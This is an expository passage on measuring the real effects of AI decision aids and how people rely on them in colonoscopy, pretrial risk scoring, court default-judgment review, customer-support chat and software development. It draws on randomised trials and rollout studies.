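An early proxy is most trustworthy when a new tool raises it the same way it rose in the research that linked it to outcomes. The adenoma detection rate was linked to later cancer in studies of endoscopists working without AI. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that the rate probably predicts later cancer because it reflects how carefully someone inspects the bowel. An endoscopist who looks behind every fold will find more adenomas and more early cancers. AI can raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas already in view, even if the endoscopist looks behind no more folds than before. The rate could then go up while the number of later cancers stays the same.

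Henry and East see signs of a worse problem in the Japanese data, where endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI and 0.7% with it. They suggest that the AI's boxes draw attention to trivial growths. Okumura's team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the figures are based on 31 and 16 cancers, and that these averaged 2 cm across, too large for the AI to make much difference. Differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. Even so, an overall detection rate could not have shown this pattern. A programme could notice one like it early by breaking its count down by size and severity.

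The added detections also have drawbacks. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that endoscopists using AI remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, a mostly harmless kind, and every removal requires laboratory work and carries a small risk of injury. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* suggests that ACCEPT, the trial in which the Polish centres took part, could show whether it does.

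In the meantime, falls in these counts are more informative than rises. If detection drops among similar patients, doctors are probably missing things, and a programme has reason to investigate at once. If detection rises, the programme can conclude that people and AI together find more, and it can use recalls, unnecessary removals and reading time to judge the added burden. It will need data on interval cancers to judge whether patients are better off, so for each person it screens now, it needs to record which version of the AI was on and who was using it.

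## Pretrial risk scores: outcomes seen only for the people released

Many American courts give judges a risk score when they decide whom to release before trial. Courts never learn how the defendants they detain would have behaved if released, which makes it hard to tell whether the score helps.

### How a score reaches the judge

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that dozens of jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which was developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant, mainly criminal history and age, to calculate two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction sets its own formula for turning these into a recommendation on release, bail and supervision. The judge sees the recommendation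 alongside the charges and can reject it.

Courts then record missed hearings and new arrests. Someone in jail can't add to either count, so a court can improve its figures just by detaining more people. Suppose judges release 700 defendants, and 70 of them miss court or are arrested again. If the judges had detained 100 of those 700 at random, the count would have dropped to about 60, even though the judges were no better at telling who was risky.

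### What the missing outcomes hide

Suppose those 700 were among 1,000 defendants, and judges detained the other 300. The failure rate among the people released is 10%, but the rate if all 1,000 had been released could be quite different, because judges try to detain the riskiest. If none of the 300 would have failed, there would have been 70 failures, or 7%. If all of them would have failed, there would have been 370, or 37%. The court can't tell from its records where in that range the rate would have fallen.

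Because of these selective labels, a court can score only some of its judges' overrides. Suppose the PSA recommended detention for 250 of the 1,000 defendants, and judges released 50 of them anyway. The court can follow those 50, and if 40 stay out of trouble, the judges spared those 40 an unnecessary stay in jail and made 10 mistakes. Judges also detained 100 people whom the PSA recommended releasing. The court can't tell whether any of those overrides was right, because it can't observe what those 100 people would have done if released.

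A report based on these records would list the cases where judges wrongly released someone but none where they wrongly detained someone, so a judge who detained everyone would appear to make no errors. The court also cannot calculate over-reliance, because when a judge follows a wrong recommendation to detain, there is no evidence that it was wrong.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County in Wisconsin tested the PSA by randomising who saw it. The county had concluded in 2014 that it might need a validated risk tool, but its leaders worried that one might affect residents unequally, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls the test the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions.

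From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners, who hold the first hearing after an arrest, received the PSA in a random half of cases. They chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, and cash bail. Some defendants pay bail and go home instead of staying in jail, but their behavior after that doesn't show what they would have done on a signature bond.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data.

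| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA and commissioner both chose signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| PSA and commissioner both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA recommended bail, commissioner chose signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended signature bond, commissioner chose bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 76% |

Commissioners matched the recommendation 76% of the time when they saw it and 70% of the time when they did not, so the PSA raised agreement by about 6 percentage points. Without a control group, a county might have credited the PSA with all of the 76%. The share of defendants given cash bail hardly changed (25% without the PSA and 26% with it), so the PSA mostly affected which defendants got cash bail, not how many.

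### Measuring a difference without knowing either total

Randomisation also avoids much of the selective-labels problem. We can illustrate this by adding to the invented court a second group of 1,000 defendants whose judges see the score.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and failed | 70 | 66 |
| Released and stayed out of trouble | 630 | 654 |
| Detained | 300 | 280 |

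Let *N* be the number in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Judges without the score released 630 of these people, so they detained *N* − 630 unnecessarily. Judges with the score detained *N* − 654 unnecessarily. When one figure is subtracted from the other, *N* cancels out:

(*N* − 630) − (*N* − 654) = 24

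The score prevented 28 wrong decisions per 1,000 (24 unnecessary detentions and 4 failures), although the total number of wrong decisions in each group is unknown.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to Dane County and found no significant difference in wrong decisions, whether the outcome was missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests. They call the estimates relatively precise. But a rough calculation from the group sizes, without their statistical adjustments, gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way for new arrests, so the interim data can't rule out a modest improvement or decline.

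The method needs no assumption about how commissioners choose whom to release, but it assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the choice between bond and bail. Defence lawyers also saw the PSA and could have told their clients about it. Commissioners also set conditions such as monitoring and drug testing, which the analysis leaves out. If the PSA changed those conditions, a signature bond would not be the same treatment in both groups.

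As in the Kenyan trial, the comparison may also understate the tool's effect, because the same commissioners handled both groups and could have applied what they learned from the PSA to both.

### Would the score do better alone?

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone, but the cases where its recommendation differed from the commissioners' decision allow a partial comparison. In the group without the PSA, following its recommendations would have meant setting bail for 195 people whom commissioners released and releasing 89 for whom they set bail. Suppose 140 of the 195 stayed out of trouble. Compared with the commissioners' decisions, following the PSA would then have added 140 unnecessary bail decisions and avoided at most 89, a net increase of at least 51, however the 89 would have behaved if released.

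The total number of errors is less certain. The PSA would also have set bail for the 55 people who failed after commissioners released them. If none of the 89 would have failed, the PSA would have made 4 fewer errors in total than the commissioners. If all of them would have failed, it would have made 174 more.

The real results follow a similar pattern. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail, especially for non-white defendants. Whether commissioners did better overall depends on the weight given to unnecessary bail. For violent crime, the data favour commissioners if unnecessary bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as releasing someone who is then arrested for violence. For missed hearings, the threshold is 1.63 times as much as releasing someone who then fails to appear. Below these thresholds, the comparison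 is inconclusive.

When Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same facts to Llama 3, which is now an old language model, it also recommended bail unnecessarily more often than the commissioners did. The researchers also looked for cases in which commissioners should see the PSA, and found that these were mainly the ones with high scores and a violence flag. Showing it only in those cases would have reduced wrong decisions about new arrests by just 1 percentage point.

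### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, January 2024) reported the final results. Commissioners had moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new arrests, 45% got a signature bond when commissioners saw the PSA and 58% when they did not. But among all defendants, 28% had a new arrest when commissioners saw the PSA and 27% when they did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

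Danser and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect" on outcomes, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The interim data covered around 40% of the cases enrolled, which implies roughly 4,700 cases in the full trial. With that many cases, the margin of error on new arrests would be about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the trial could rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

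They suggest that bail itself may do little to prevent misconduct. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that holds for defendants with a score of 5, moving 13% of them from bond to bail would reduce misconduct by only 0.65 percentage points (0.13 × 0.05). No trial of this size could detect that, and even a perfect risk score could prevent little misconduct through bail decisions alone.

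They also suspect that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County, because defendants with high scores missed court only slightly more often than defendants with low scores. This evidence is weaker, since it comes only from people who spent at least a day out of jail. If commissioners kept the most worrying high scorers in jail, the high scorers who got out would look safer than high scorers in general.

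### The same score in Utah

In a second trial, in four Utah counties, the PSA moved judges' decisions in the opposite direction. Its recommendations there were more lenient than the judges' decisions, whereas in Dane County they were harsher than the commissioners'. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests in Utah and found that judges set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and 46.1% with it. The formula and the judges both differed between the two places, so a court can't assume that a version tested elsewhere will have the same effect on its own judges.

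Imai and colleagues also wanted to tell which defendants bail would stop from offending and which would behave the same either way. Randomising the PSA isn't enough for that, so they assumed that their data included everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. The assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts, because judges there decided from files without a hearing, and the researchers had the files, including the police officer's account of each arrest.

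Whether judges did better with the PSA depended on how much weight Imai and colleagues gave to avoiding bail and to avoiding new offences. The more weight they gave to avoiding bail, the better the PSA looked, because it made judges more lenient. A court therefore needs to decide how many unnecessary bail decisions it would accept to prevent one new offence before it can say whether the PSA is working.

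### Which judges should override?

Average results can also hide large differences between judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a US city. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. They also found that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

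Ben-Michael and colleagues group this work with studies that use the near-random assignment of cases to judges. If judges see similar defendants, a lenient judge's cases give some idea of how a strict judge's detainees would have behaved. Suppose the strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 70 fail, and the lenient one releases 900 of 1,000, of whom 120 fail. If everyone were released, the failure rate would be between 12% and 22% based on the lenient judge's cases, compared with 7% to 37% based on the strict judge's. The comparison is not valid if some judges get harder cases, for example because they work night shifts.

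Angelova and colleagues' finding need not conflict with the Dane County result, in which the PSA alone set more unnecessary bail than the commissioners. The Dane County formula recommended bail for about 36% of defendants, while commissioners without it set bail for 25%. A rule that sets bail that much more often will usually set more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as a person can. A county in that position could raise the threshold for recommending bail before deciding that the score is useless.

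A court might want to give its best judges more freedom to override and ask the others to explain their overrides, but its records may not be enough to identify the best judges. If a judge releases 50 people against advice and a quarter of them fail, the margin of error on that rate is about 12 percentage points either way. The records also can't show how many of the people the judge detained against advice would have failed if released.

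### Kentucky's return to old habits

A trial that ends after two or three years may not show how judges will use a score later. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied over a million criminal cases there. Judges changed how they set bail, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and missed hearings and pretrial crime rose too.

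The changes then faded. Soon after the law took effect, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that rise had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways". This is drift in how people use a model. Checking the score's accuracy would not have revealed it, but a monthly count of overrides might have.

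It is less clear why judges went back. They may have gradually become more cautious because they hear about it when someone they released commits a crime, but never learn that someone they detained would have behaved well. A change in the kinds of cases before them could have had a similar effect.

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not get a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and Albright suggests this was partly because judges had less to lose from a mistake. Elections can instead push judges toward detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk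 defendants much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal. Pretrial misconduct barely changed. A court that measured its agreement rate in an election season could mistake the temporary increase for growing trust in the score.

### A court task with right answers

Courts also make decisions that reviewers can check afterwards, whichever way they go. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment. Court staff check whether its documents meet the legal requirements. The documents remain available whether or not the court grants the request, so reviewers can establish what the decision should have been.

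Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, did this for 188 cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted a judgment. Three trained law students checked each case independently, and the majority view counted as the right answer. By that standard, 4% of cases had defects that should have prevented a judgment, and 10% had errors that should have reduced the amount. These answers cover only what the documents show, not whether the defendant owed the money.

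The researchers then had 66 other law students review cases, with or without an AI assistant that made recommendations and cited passages in the files. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and about 26% faster. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The exception was whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, where the assistant alone was right 93% of the time and people using it were right 91% of the time.

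Because some students worked without the assistant, Worledge and colleagues could also count how often it misled people. They counted over-reliance only when a student followed wrong advice on a question that an unassisted student had answered correctly. Suppose the assistant is wrong 20 times, students follow it 8 of those times, and unassisted students answer 5 of those 8 questions correctly. The usual formula gives an over-reliance rate of 8 in 20, or 40%. But students would probably have got 3 of the 8 wrong anyway, so the assistant caused only 5 of the errors. Worledge and colleagues found a few cases of over-reliance for most requirements, though students caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

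The test is limited because the students were new to the task and had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys average about four. The students also used the assistant for only a few hours, so the study can't show whether they would have checked it less carefully after months of use. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court that could show this.

### What the courts did with the findings

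Dane County extended the PSA four years before the final results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, told officials that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. This left the county without a comparison group, so it could not tell whether commissioners' use of the PSA was changing, as judges' use had in Kentucky. Withholding the PSA in one hearing in ten would have kept a small comparison group.

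After the results arrived, the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still described the PSA as a tool in use. It reports one change to the pretrial process, an earlier first hearing for defendants, but dates this to the early stages of the research. The council had been on hiatus for over a year for lack of staff, and its pretrial subcommittee could not meet. In February 2026 the county announced a 12-month review of its pretrial system, according to WisPolitics' *Dane County* (2026), but the announcement does not mention the trial or the PSA. None of these documents reports a change to the PSA's thresholds, to commissioners' training or to the rules for using it.

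There is no clear evidence of refinement in Kentucky either. The Intercept's 2020 article quotes a local researcher who said judges were overriding the tool's findings, but describes no attempt to correct this. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that the way courts have introduced these tools has limited their benefits. Courts could refine how they use the tools by changing the threshold for recommending bail, showing the score only in certain cases, or giving judges regular feedback on their overrides. The Dane County and Utah trials compared judges who had the score with judges who did not, so neither shows which of these changes would work.

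## Customer support: comparing agents with and without AI suggestions

Call centres are easier to monitor than courts. They handle far more cases, software already records nearly everything their staff do, and within days they can see which customers have come back with the same problem. But many centres judge their staff mainly by speed, even though staff can close a conversation quickly without solving the problem.

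### The workflow and its measures

In the usual arrangement, a customer types a question into a chat window and a human agent answers. A language model reads the conversation and shows only the agent a suggested reply, diagnosis or link to a help page. The agent can send the suggestion unchanged, edit it or ignore it. Many agents handle several chats at once.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
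|---|---|---|
| Handling time | Length of a chat | Falls if agents rush customers |
| Issues resolved per hour | Chats counted as resolved | Depends on what counts as resolved |
| Escalations | Requests for a manager | Fall if customers give up |
| Repeat contacts | Customers who return with the same problem | Miss customers who give up |
| Customer ratings | A survey after the chat | Few customers answer, often before they know whether the solution worked |

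### A staggered rollout

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their chats lasted about 40 minutes on average. The AI tool used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, further trained on the company's own chats, with extra weight given to those of its best agents.

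The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each agent first needed a three-hour training session, and only two people taught these sessions. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October to 70% in January, so for months agents with the tool worked alongside colleagues who did not yet have it.

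Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 chats per hour, and agents who never got it resolved 1.7. Much of that gap had nothing to do with the tool, because the agents who received it were already resolving 2.0 beforehand. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 is also misleading, since agents get faster with experience. A staggered rollout allows a better comparison, called difference-in-differences:

effect = change among agents who got the tool − change over the same months among agents without it

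If agents with AI suggestions go from 2.0 to 2.5 resolutions per hour while agents without them go from 2.0 to 2.2, the estimated effect of the tool is 0.3 resolutions per hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this kind of comparison for every month of the rollout, adjusting for each agent's usual performance and months of experience. They found a gain of 0.30 resolutions per hour, or 15%.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That would be wrong if managers gave the tool first to agents who were about to improve anyway. As a check, the researchers replaced each agent's access date with the date the first member of their team got access, and the estimate rose to 0.55. Other statistical methods designed for staggered rollouts gave estimates between 0.22 and 0.58, or 11% to 29%. The tool clearly raised output, but the size of the increase,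 estimated at 15%, is less certain.

Nearly all of the gain came from speed. Chats became 8.5% shorter and agents handled 15% more of them per hour, partly by working on several at once. The share of chats resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, but that rise could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction did not change.

### Novices gained most

The least skilled fifth of agents gained 0.53 resolutions per hour, and the most skilled fifth gained 0.02. Less experienced agents also gained more, with an increase of 0.71 for those in their first month and 0.03 for those with more than a year. New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 resolutions per hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months.

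The average gain therefore depends on how experienced the centre's agents are. If fewer agents leave and the staff become more experienced, the average gain will shrink even if the tool works as well as before. A company should track the gain separately for new and experienced agents before it blames the model for a decline.

### How closely agents follow suggestions

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured adherence, the share of suggestions that an agent adopts by copying the text or typing something very similar. Average adherence was 38%. Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained 0.43 resolutions per hour, and those who followed the fewest gained 0.21. Following more suggestions may have caused the larger gain, or the agents with the most to gain may have been the most willing to follow them.

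Agents followed more of the AI's suggestions over time, especially those who at first followed fewer than a fifth, whose adherence rose by more than half within five months. Agents with over a year's experience initially followed 30% of suggestions, compared with 37% for those with less than three months' experience, but caught up over the same period.

Adherence is a form of agreement rate, so the rise could mean that agents had learned the tool's value or that they had stopped thinking about its suggestions. As in Dane County, agents would probably have matched some of the suggestions without seeing them, especially top agents, whose chats the model learned from. A company could measure how often this happens by running the model in shadow mode for agents who don't have the tool.

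### What happened when the tool failed

The tool sometimes broke down for minutes or hours, once because an engineer's load test crashed it, and some agents stopped receiving suggestions. These outages were a natural experiment in whether agents had learned from the tool or only relied on it. If they had learned from it, their chats during an outage should still have been shorter than before they had the tool, whereas if they had only relied on it, their chats should have returned to at least their old length.

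When the tool went down, agents who had used it for only a month were little faster than before they had it, but those who had used it longer finished chats in 15–25% less time. Only agents who had followed many of its suggestions showed this improvement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that agents learned lasting skills by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall gain. When the tool was working, chats were only 10–15% shorter than before, so taken literally, the outage results imply that agents were faster without its help. More likely, different kinds of chats came in during outages, or the estimates are noisy. The outage estimates range from about 9 minutes shorter to 1 minute longer, depending on how long agents had had the tool.

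Chats in the outage comparison were also getting shorter before agents had the tool, by about 2 minutes overall and 3 to 4 minutes among the agents who later followed the most suggestions. Some of the apparent learning may have been that trend continuing.

The test also can't show whether agents solved problems as well without the tool, because the company calculated resolution rates only by month. It leaves open whether experienced staff lose skills over years of use, as endoscopists may. A company could run a stronger test by switching suggestions off for a random share of chats and counting how many of those customers return. This would carry little risk, since a missing suggestion in a support chat is far less dangerous than a missing sepsis alert.

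### A randomised experiment at Alibaba

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a similar tool on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. They randomly gave it to 2,895 of 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job, for four weeks from 23 January 2024. The agents dealt with refunds, exchanges and late deliveries in chats of about eight minutes.

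| | Effect of having the tool |
|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 7.9% shorter |
| Length of chat | 1.1% shorter |
| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.04 points higher |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 1.2 percentage points lower |
| Customers who returned with the same problem within three days | No change |

Agents used a suggestion in 21.5% of their chats and sent it unedited in about four-fifths of those. The share of chats with unedited suggestions grew during the experiment, while the share with edited ones stayed level.

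To estimate the effect of using the tool rather than just having it, Ni and colleagues divided the effect of access by the increase in use that access produced. For ratings, that is 0.042 / 0.228, or 0.18 points. The calculation assumes that having the tool makes no difference in chats where agents don't use its suggestions. Agents who never used it showed no significant effects, which supports the assumption. But if regular users learn from the suggestions, as the outage results imply, they will also do better in chats where they don't use them, and the calculation will overstate the effect of each use.

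About 38% of chats led to another contact within three days, and the margin of error on the tool's effect on this rate was less than half a percentage point either way. Ni and colleagues point out that the tool did not change what agents were allowed to offer. It could help an agent explain a refund rule faster and more pleasantly, but the customer still got the same refund.

Alibaba gave the tool to all its agents on 20 February, the day after the experiment ended. The three-day wait for the last chats was not over, and the company had not tested the tool on agents with more than a year's experience.

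### Why the best agents may have got worse

In both studies, quality fell among the best agents. At the software company, the most skilled fifth resolved a slightly smaller share of chats and received slightly lower satisfaction scores after getting the tool. At Alibaba, the agents customers had rated highest saw their ratings fall by 0.28 points and their rate of repeat contacts rise by 0.9 percentage points.

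Over-reliance is one possible reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the most skilled agents increased their adherence to the suggestions as quickly as everyone else, though they gained almost nothing from it. They suggest that top agents may accept an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better reply. Bonuses for targets such as chats per hour could encourage this, and managers estimated that these bonuses made up 20–40% of take-home pay. The model also keeps learning from top agents' chats, so if those chats increasingly consist of its own suggestions, it will have fewer new solutions to learn from. One manager said some contact centres now ask skilled agents to review suggestions and write better ones.

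Ni and colleagues found little evidence that agents at Alibaba over-relied on AI suggestions. The top-rated fifth of agents used suggestions in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-rated fifth. The top-rated agents used suggestions in 19.7% of chats when the model's diagnosis matched the category they recorded at the end, and in 15.5% when it did not. The difference is small, so they were not very selective. This comparison can also miss the errors that matter most, because an agent who accepts a wrong diagnosis will probably record the wrong category too, and the case will count as a match.

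Instead, Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted how top agents handle several chats at once. It increased the time these agents spent away from a customer on other chats and slowed their replies later in the conversation. Repeat contacts within ten minutes also rose. The increase in time away is only borderline significant, but a company could test the explanation by limiting simultaneous chats for a random half of its best agents. If quality recovers, the problem was handling several chats at once, and training agents to check suggestions more carefully would not have fixed it.

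Regression to the mean could also explain part of the decline, because both studies identified the top agents by their recent results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this using resolutions per hour, which rose in every skill group, but the measures that fell were resolution rate and satisfaction.

Alibaba's control group should correct for regression to the mean, provided that the analysis compares top-rated agents who have the tool with top-rated agents who don't. Ni and colleagues describe the comparison that way, but their figures are hard to reconcile with it. Among agents with the tool, average ratings rose by 0.80 points in the lowest-rated fifth and fell by 0.16 in the highest. The tool's estimated effects on those two groups are +0.81 and −0.28. This implies that without the tool, the lowest-rated agents' ratings would have barely changed and the highest-rated agents' would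 have risen, whereas regression to the mean would raise the lowest ratings and lower the highest. The estimated effects on ratings may therefore be exaggerated for both groups. The rise in repeat contacts is harder to dismiss, because the researchers didn't use repeat contacts to rank the agents.

### Faster chats and unsolved problems

A tool can raise the number of chats that agents close while reducing the number of problems they solve, as in this invented example.

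| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chats closed per hour | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Customers who return with the same problem | 25% | 40% |
| Problems solved for good per hour | 1.50 | 1.44 |

A dashboard of closed chats would show a 20% improvement, although agents solve 4% fewer problems. Each returning customer makes output look higher, because the second chat counts as another closed case.

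The repeat-contact rate exposes this. It also shows whether faster chats save any work. If the same share of customers returns after every chat, then

agent time per problem = time per chat / (1 − share who return)

At Alibaba, the tool cut chat length by 1.1%. A rise in the repeat-contact rate from 38% to 38.7% would have cancelled out this cut. The average rate did not rise by that much, so the tool probably saved a little time overall. But the top-rated agents had more repeat contacts and no significant reduction in chat length, so they probably spent more time on each problem.

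It takes more repeat contacts to cancel out a larger time saving. L'Oréal reports that AI tools cut its handling time by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Advisers who used to click through about 15 screens to issue a discount code can now type a request. If a quarter of customers used to return, that share would have to reach 73% before L'Oréal lost the time it had saved. Customers could be worse off long before then, so the company needs to track repeat contacts as well as handling time.

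A useful count of repeat contacts has to link contacts by customer and problem, including those that move from chat to telephone, and attribute them to the configuration that handled the first contact. It will still include people who return only to ask about a slow refund, and miss those who give up on getting help. Staff can check a sample of customers who never came back, for instance by looking up whether the promised refund arrived.

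Measures based on the conversation are less reliable, because the tool changes what people write. At the software company, customers' messages became much more positive in tone, and requests for a manager, which had occurred in about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter. Customer satisfaction in surveys stayed the same. The company's resolution rate took later contacts into account, which is a strength, but the algorithm that calculated it also used the text of the chat, so more polite conversations might have looked more successful.

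### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further and had an AI assistant answer customers directly. In February 2024, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and done the work of 700 full-time agents (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected a $40 million benefit, according to Fortune (2024).

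These are Klarna's own claims, not the results of an independent test. Klarna was right to count repeat inquiries, but some of the 25% fall could come from customers who gave up. The satisfaction figures are hard to interpret because the assistant and the human agents probably handled different problems. If the assistant answers simple questions and passes on the rest, human agents can get the same average score while doing a much harder job.

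In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fisher, 2025, *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*). The company was hiring people again (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which remote workers log in to answer customers, and quotes Siemiatkowski as saying that customers should always be able to reach a human. He soon clarified that Klarna was not abandoning AI in customer service, according to March (2025) in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

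Siemiatkowski's admission is not independent evidence either, though companies rarely gain much from admitting to poor service. It does not necessarily contradict the 2024 figures, which covered only one month. Quality could have fallen later, or average satisfaction could have stayed the same while customers with difficult problems got worse service. Tracking repeat contacts for each type of problem, starting before the launch, would help distinguish between these possibilities and would show whether bringing people back has helped.

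## Software development: activity logs, incidents and developers' own estimates

Software companies keep an even fuller record of their staff's work than call centres do. Every change to a program leaves a dated entry showing who made it, who approved it and whether someone later undid it. But these companies have no agreed unit of output. One developer may improve a product more by deleting ten lines of code than another does by adding a thousand.

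AI coding tools come in two main forms. A coding assistant suggests the next few lines while a developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores them. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, takes an instruction, then edits files, runs commands and tests the result, while the developer approves each action or lets it proceed without approval. The finished work usually becomes a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code. The company then deploys the code to its users and reverts the change if it causes problems.

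### What the logs can reveal

| What the company logs | Possible sign of over-reliance | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | Developers accept more of them, and faster | The suggestions have improved |
| Code later rewritten | Developers soon have to fix code they accepted | The product's requirements changed |
| Review time | Reviewers approve large changes in minutes | Automated tests now catch more errors |
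| Failed changes | Teams revert more changes | Teams attempt harder changes |
| Incidents | More failures come from errors a reviewer could have seen | The company deploys more changes |
| Recovery time | Staff struggle to repair code they never understood | The failures are harder to fix |

All six measures miss over-reliance that has not yet caused damage. If a reviewer approves a faulty change and nothing triggers the fault for a year, the logs will show no problem that year.

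The acceptance rate is the easiest measure to collect. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) defines it as accepted suggestions divided by accepted plus rejected ones, which makes it a form of agreement rate. The study's pilots showed that developers who rejected a suggestion within 0.3 seconds were dismissing it blindly. Suppose developers accept 30 of 100 suggestions and reject 70, 35 of them blindly. The acceptance rate is 30%. If the tool learns not to interrupt at bad moments and the 35 blind rejections disappear, the rate rises to 46% (30 of 65), although developers accept the same 30 suggestions.

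An accepted suggestion isn't necessarily valuable, because the developer may delete it a minute later or may have missed a mistake in it. Lines of code are no better as a measure, since an AI tool can write the same function at greater length. The amount of work in a pull request can change too. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* says that developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests. If both figures cover the same work, each task took about 64% more pull requests on average (1.98 / 1.21), so a manager who counted pull requests would greatly overstate the gain in completed tasks.

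### Code that people rewrite or revert

Measurements of how long code lasts, which might seem a better test of quality, depend heavily on how researchers count. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes earlier studies that disagree. Popescu and colleagues found that human code outlasts code from every agent they examined, while Xia and Miller found that human and agent code last about equally long but that people fix defects more often in agents' code.

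Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 open-source projects and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on whether lines were treated as independent evidence. When they were, 15 of the 22 analyses that compared code across projects showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did after allowing for similarities between lines in the same project, which is no more than shuffled labels would produce.

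The allowance matters because a single edit can rewrite thousands of lines. The projects contributed about 4,000 lines each on average. By the formula used for patients of the same clinician in Kenya, even a slight similarity between lines of the same project (a ρ of 0.01) would shrink the effective sample about 41-fold, to about 21,000 unrelated lines. A company that analyses its own code has only a few projects to compare, so it could easily mistake the effect of rewriting one project for an effect of its AI tool.

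Code that goes unchanged for a long time isn't necessarily good either. Developers may leave it alone because it works, because nobody uses it or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

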